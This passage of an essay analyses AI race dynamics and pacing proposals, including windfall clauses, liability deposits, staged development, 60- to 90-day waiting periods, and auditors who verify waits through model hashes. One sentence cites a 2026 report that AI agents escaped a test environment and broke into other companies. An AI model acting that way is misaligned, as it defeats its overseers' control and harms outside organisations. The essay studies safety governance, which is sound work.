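If a loser can't protect its own reserve, it might instead hold a claim on the winner's prize. Tan discusses *windfall clauses*, agreements made before a race to redistribute the profits afterwards. In his model they increase *S*, the follower's share, and with an equal split no prize is large enough to start a race. Smaller shares do much less. With the same figures as before (a cost of 1, an 80% chance of safety and a loss of 100), the thresholds are:

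| Follower's share | States race for a prize above | Deployment is worthwhile above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 35 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 49% | 62.5 | 51.5 |

A larger share for the follower discourages racing, but it also leaves less for the leader, so the prize must be larger to make deployment worthwhile. The suicide region disappears only when the follower gets almost half. The spending model gives a similar result. If the loser forfeits its savings but receives part of the winner's 10, a party with log utility should still spend its whole budget unless the loser's part is more than about 38%.

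The winner would also have to keep its promise. No court can make a state with lasting dominance pay, as it could a company, and the promise falls due just when the winner has least reason to honour it. Rivals can avoid this difficulty by sharing before the race is over, either by merging their projects or by exchanging discoveries as they make them, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. They then don't have to wait for a windfall. A party to a joint project can still try to seize it, but would have to do so before becoming dominant.

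Tan's other proposal is to make the leader alone liable for part of the damage, paid from money it deposits in advance. If the leader stood to lose an extra 10 in a disaster, the states would race only for prizes above 3.75, up from 1.25. Such a deposit could deter a company from causing a financial crash or a power failure. It would not further deter a developer from risking extinction, because losing the deposit would not matter to a developer that had died with everyone else.

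### Building in stages

A developer can also keep some time in reserve by studying a trained model before deciding how to use it, whereas a gambler who has staked everything on one throw cannot stop partway. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI paused its training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies.

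Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risks very small by choosing how they build. This is a fair objection to the betting analogy, since Kelly's gambler only chooses how much to bet on a coin whose odds he can't change. Staged development is valuable mainly because it can change the odds of disaster.

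How long a developer should delay depends on how bad it considers defeat. Suppose it would certainly finish first without waiting, but with the 15% risk of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model. Waiting would reduce the risk to 6% but might let a rival overtake it. If the developer considers defeat as bad as catastrophe, it should wait only if its chance of being overtaken is below about 10%, because a 90% chance of finishing first times a 94% chance of safety is about 85%, the same as its chance of a safe victory without waiting. If it values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, and the rival would run the 15% risk, it should accept a chance of up to about 17%. Reducing enmity therefore gives developers more reason to take time for safety, even without an agreement to slow down.

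In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time" as AI takes over AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The tools would make it possible to hold something back, but the statement did not commit anyone to doing so.

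Amodei made the idea more specific. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

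The developer keeps its new model during the wait and can go on testing it, so it gives up only the head start that the model would have given its research. That makes the stake divisible almost by the day, though a day of waiting does not cause exactly a day of delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They consider even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait small, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

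As with a state's AI budget, the visible size of a concession is a poor measure of its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait to delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's postponement of training looks larger than its 14-day wait, and Amodei called it "very substantial". But because other research continues, Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

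The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day offer almost worthless. He had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) revises that proposed speed to 85. Amodei says stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

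A developer's lead is its main protection if it waits. Gould and Bostock estimate that a developer that waited 60 days with each new model could lose a lead of up to four months to an otherwise equal rival that never waited. Waiting longer would require rivals to wait too, and each would want proof that the others were waiting. Anthropic admitted in a blog post, quoted by the Wall Street Journal reporters Olson and Schechner, that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever continued during a pause could take the lead.

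To make waiting easier to check, annawang suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) that a developer send an auditor a *hash*, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. The developer would then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, and an auditor could release a model early in an emergency. The hash would establish when the wait began, but the auditor would still need enough access to notice a model that the developer never registered.

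A country that slows down alone may lose less of its lead than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. A rival that could advance just as quickly on its own would close the gap by the full length of the delay.
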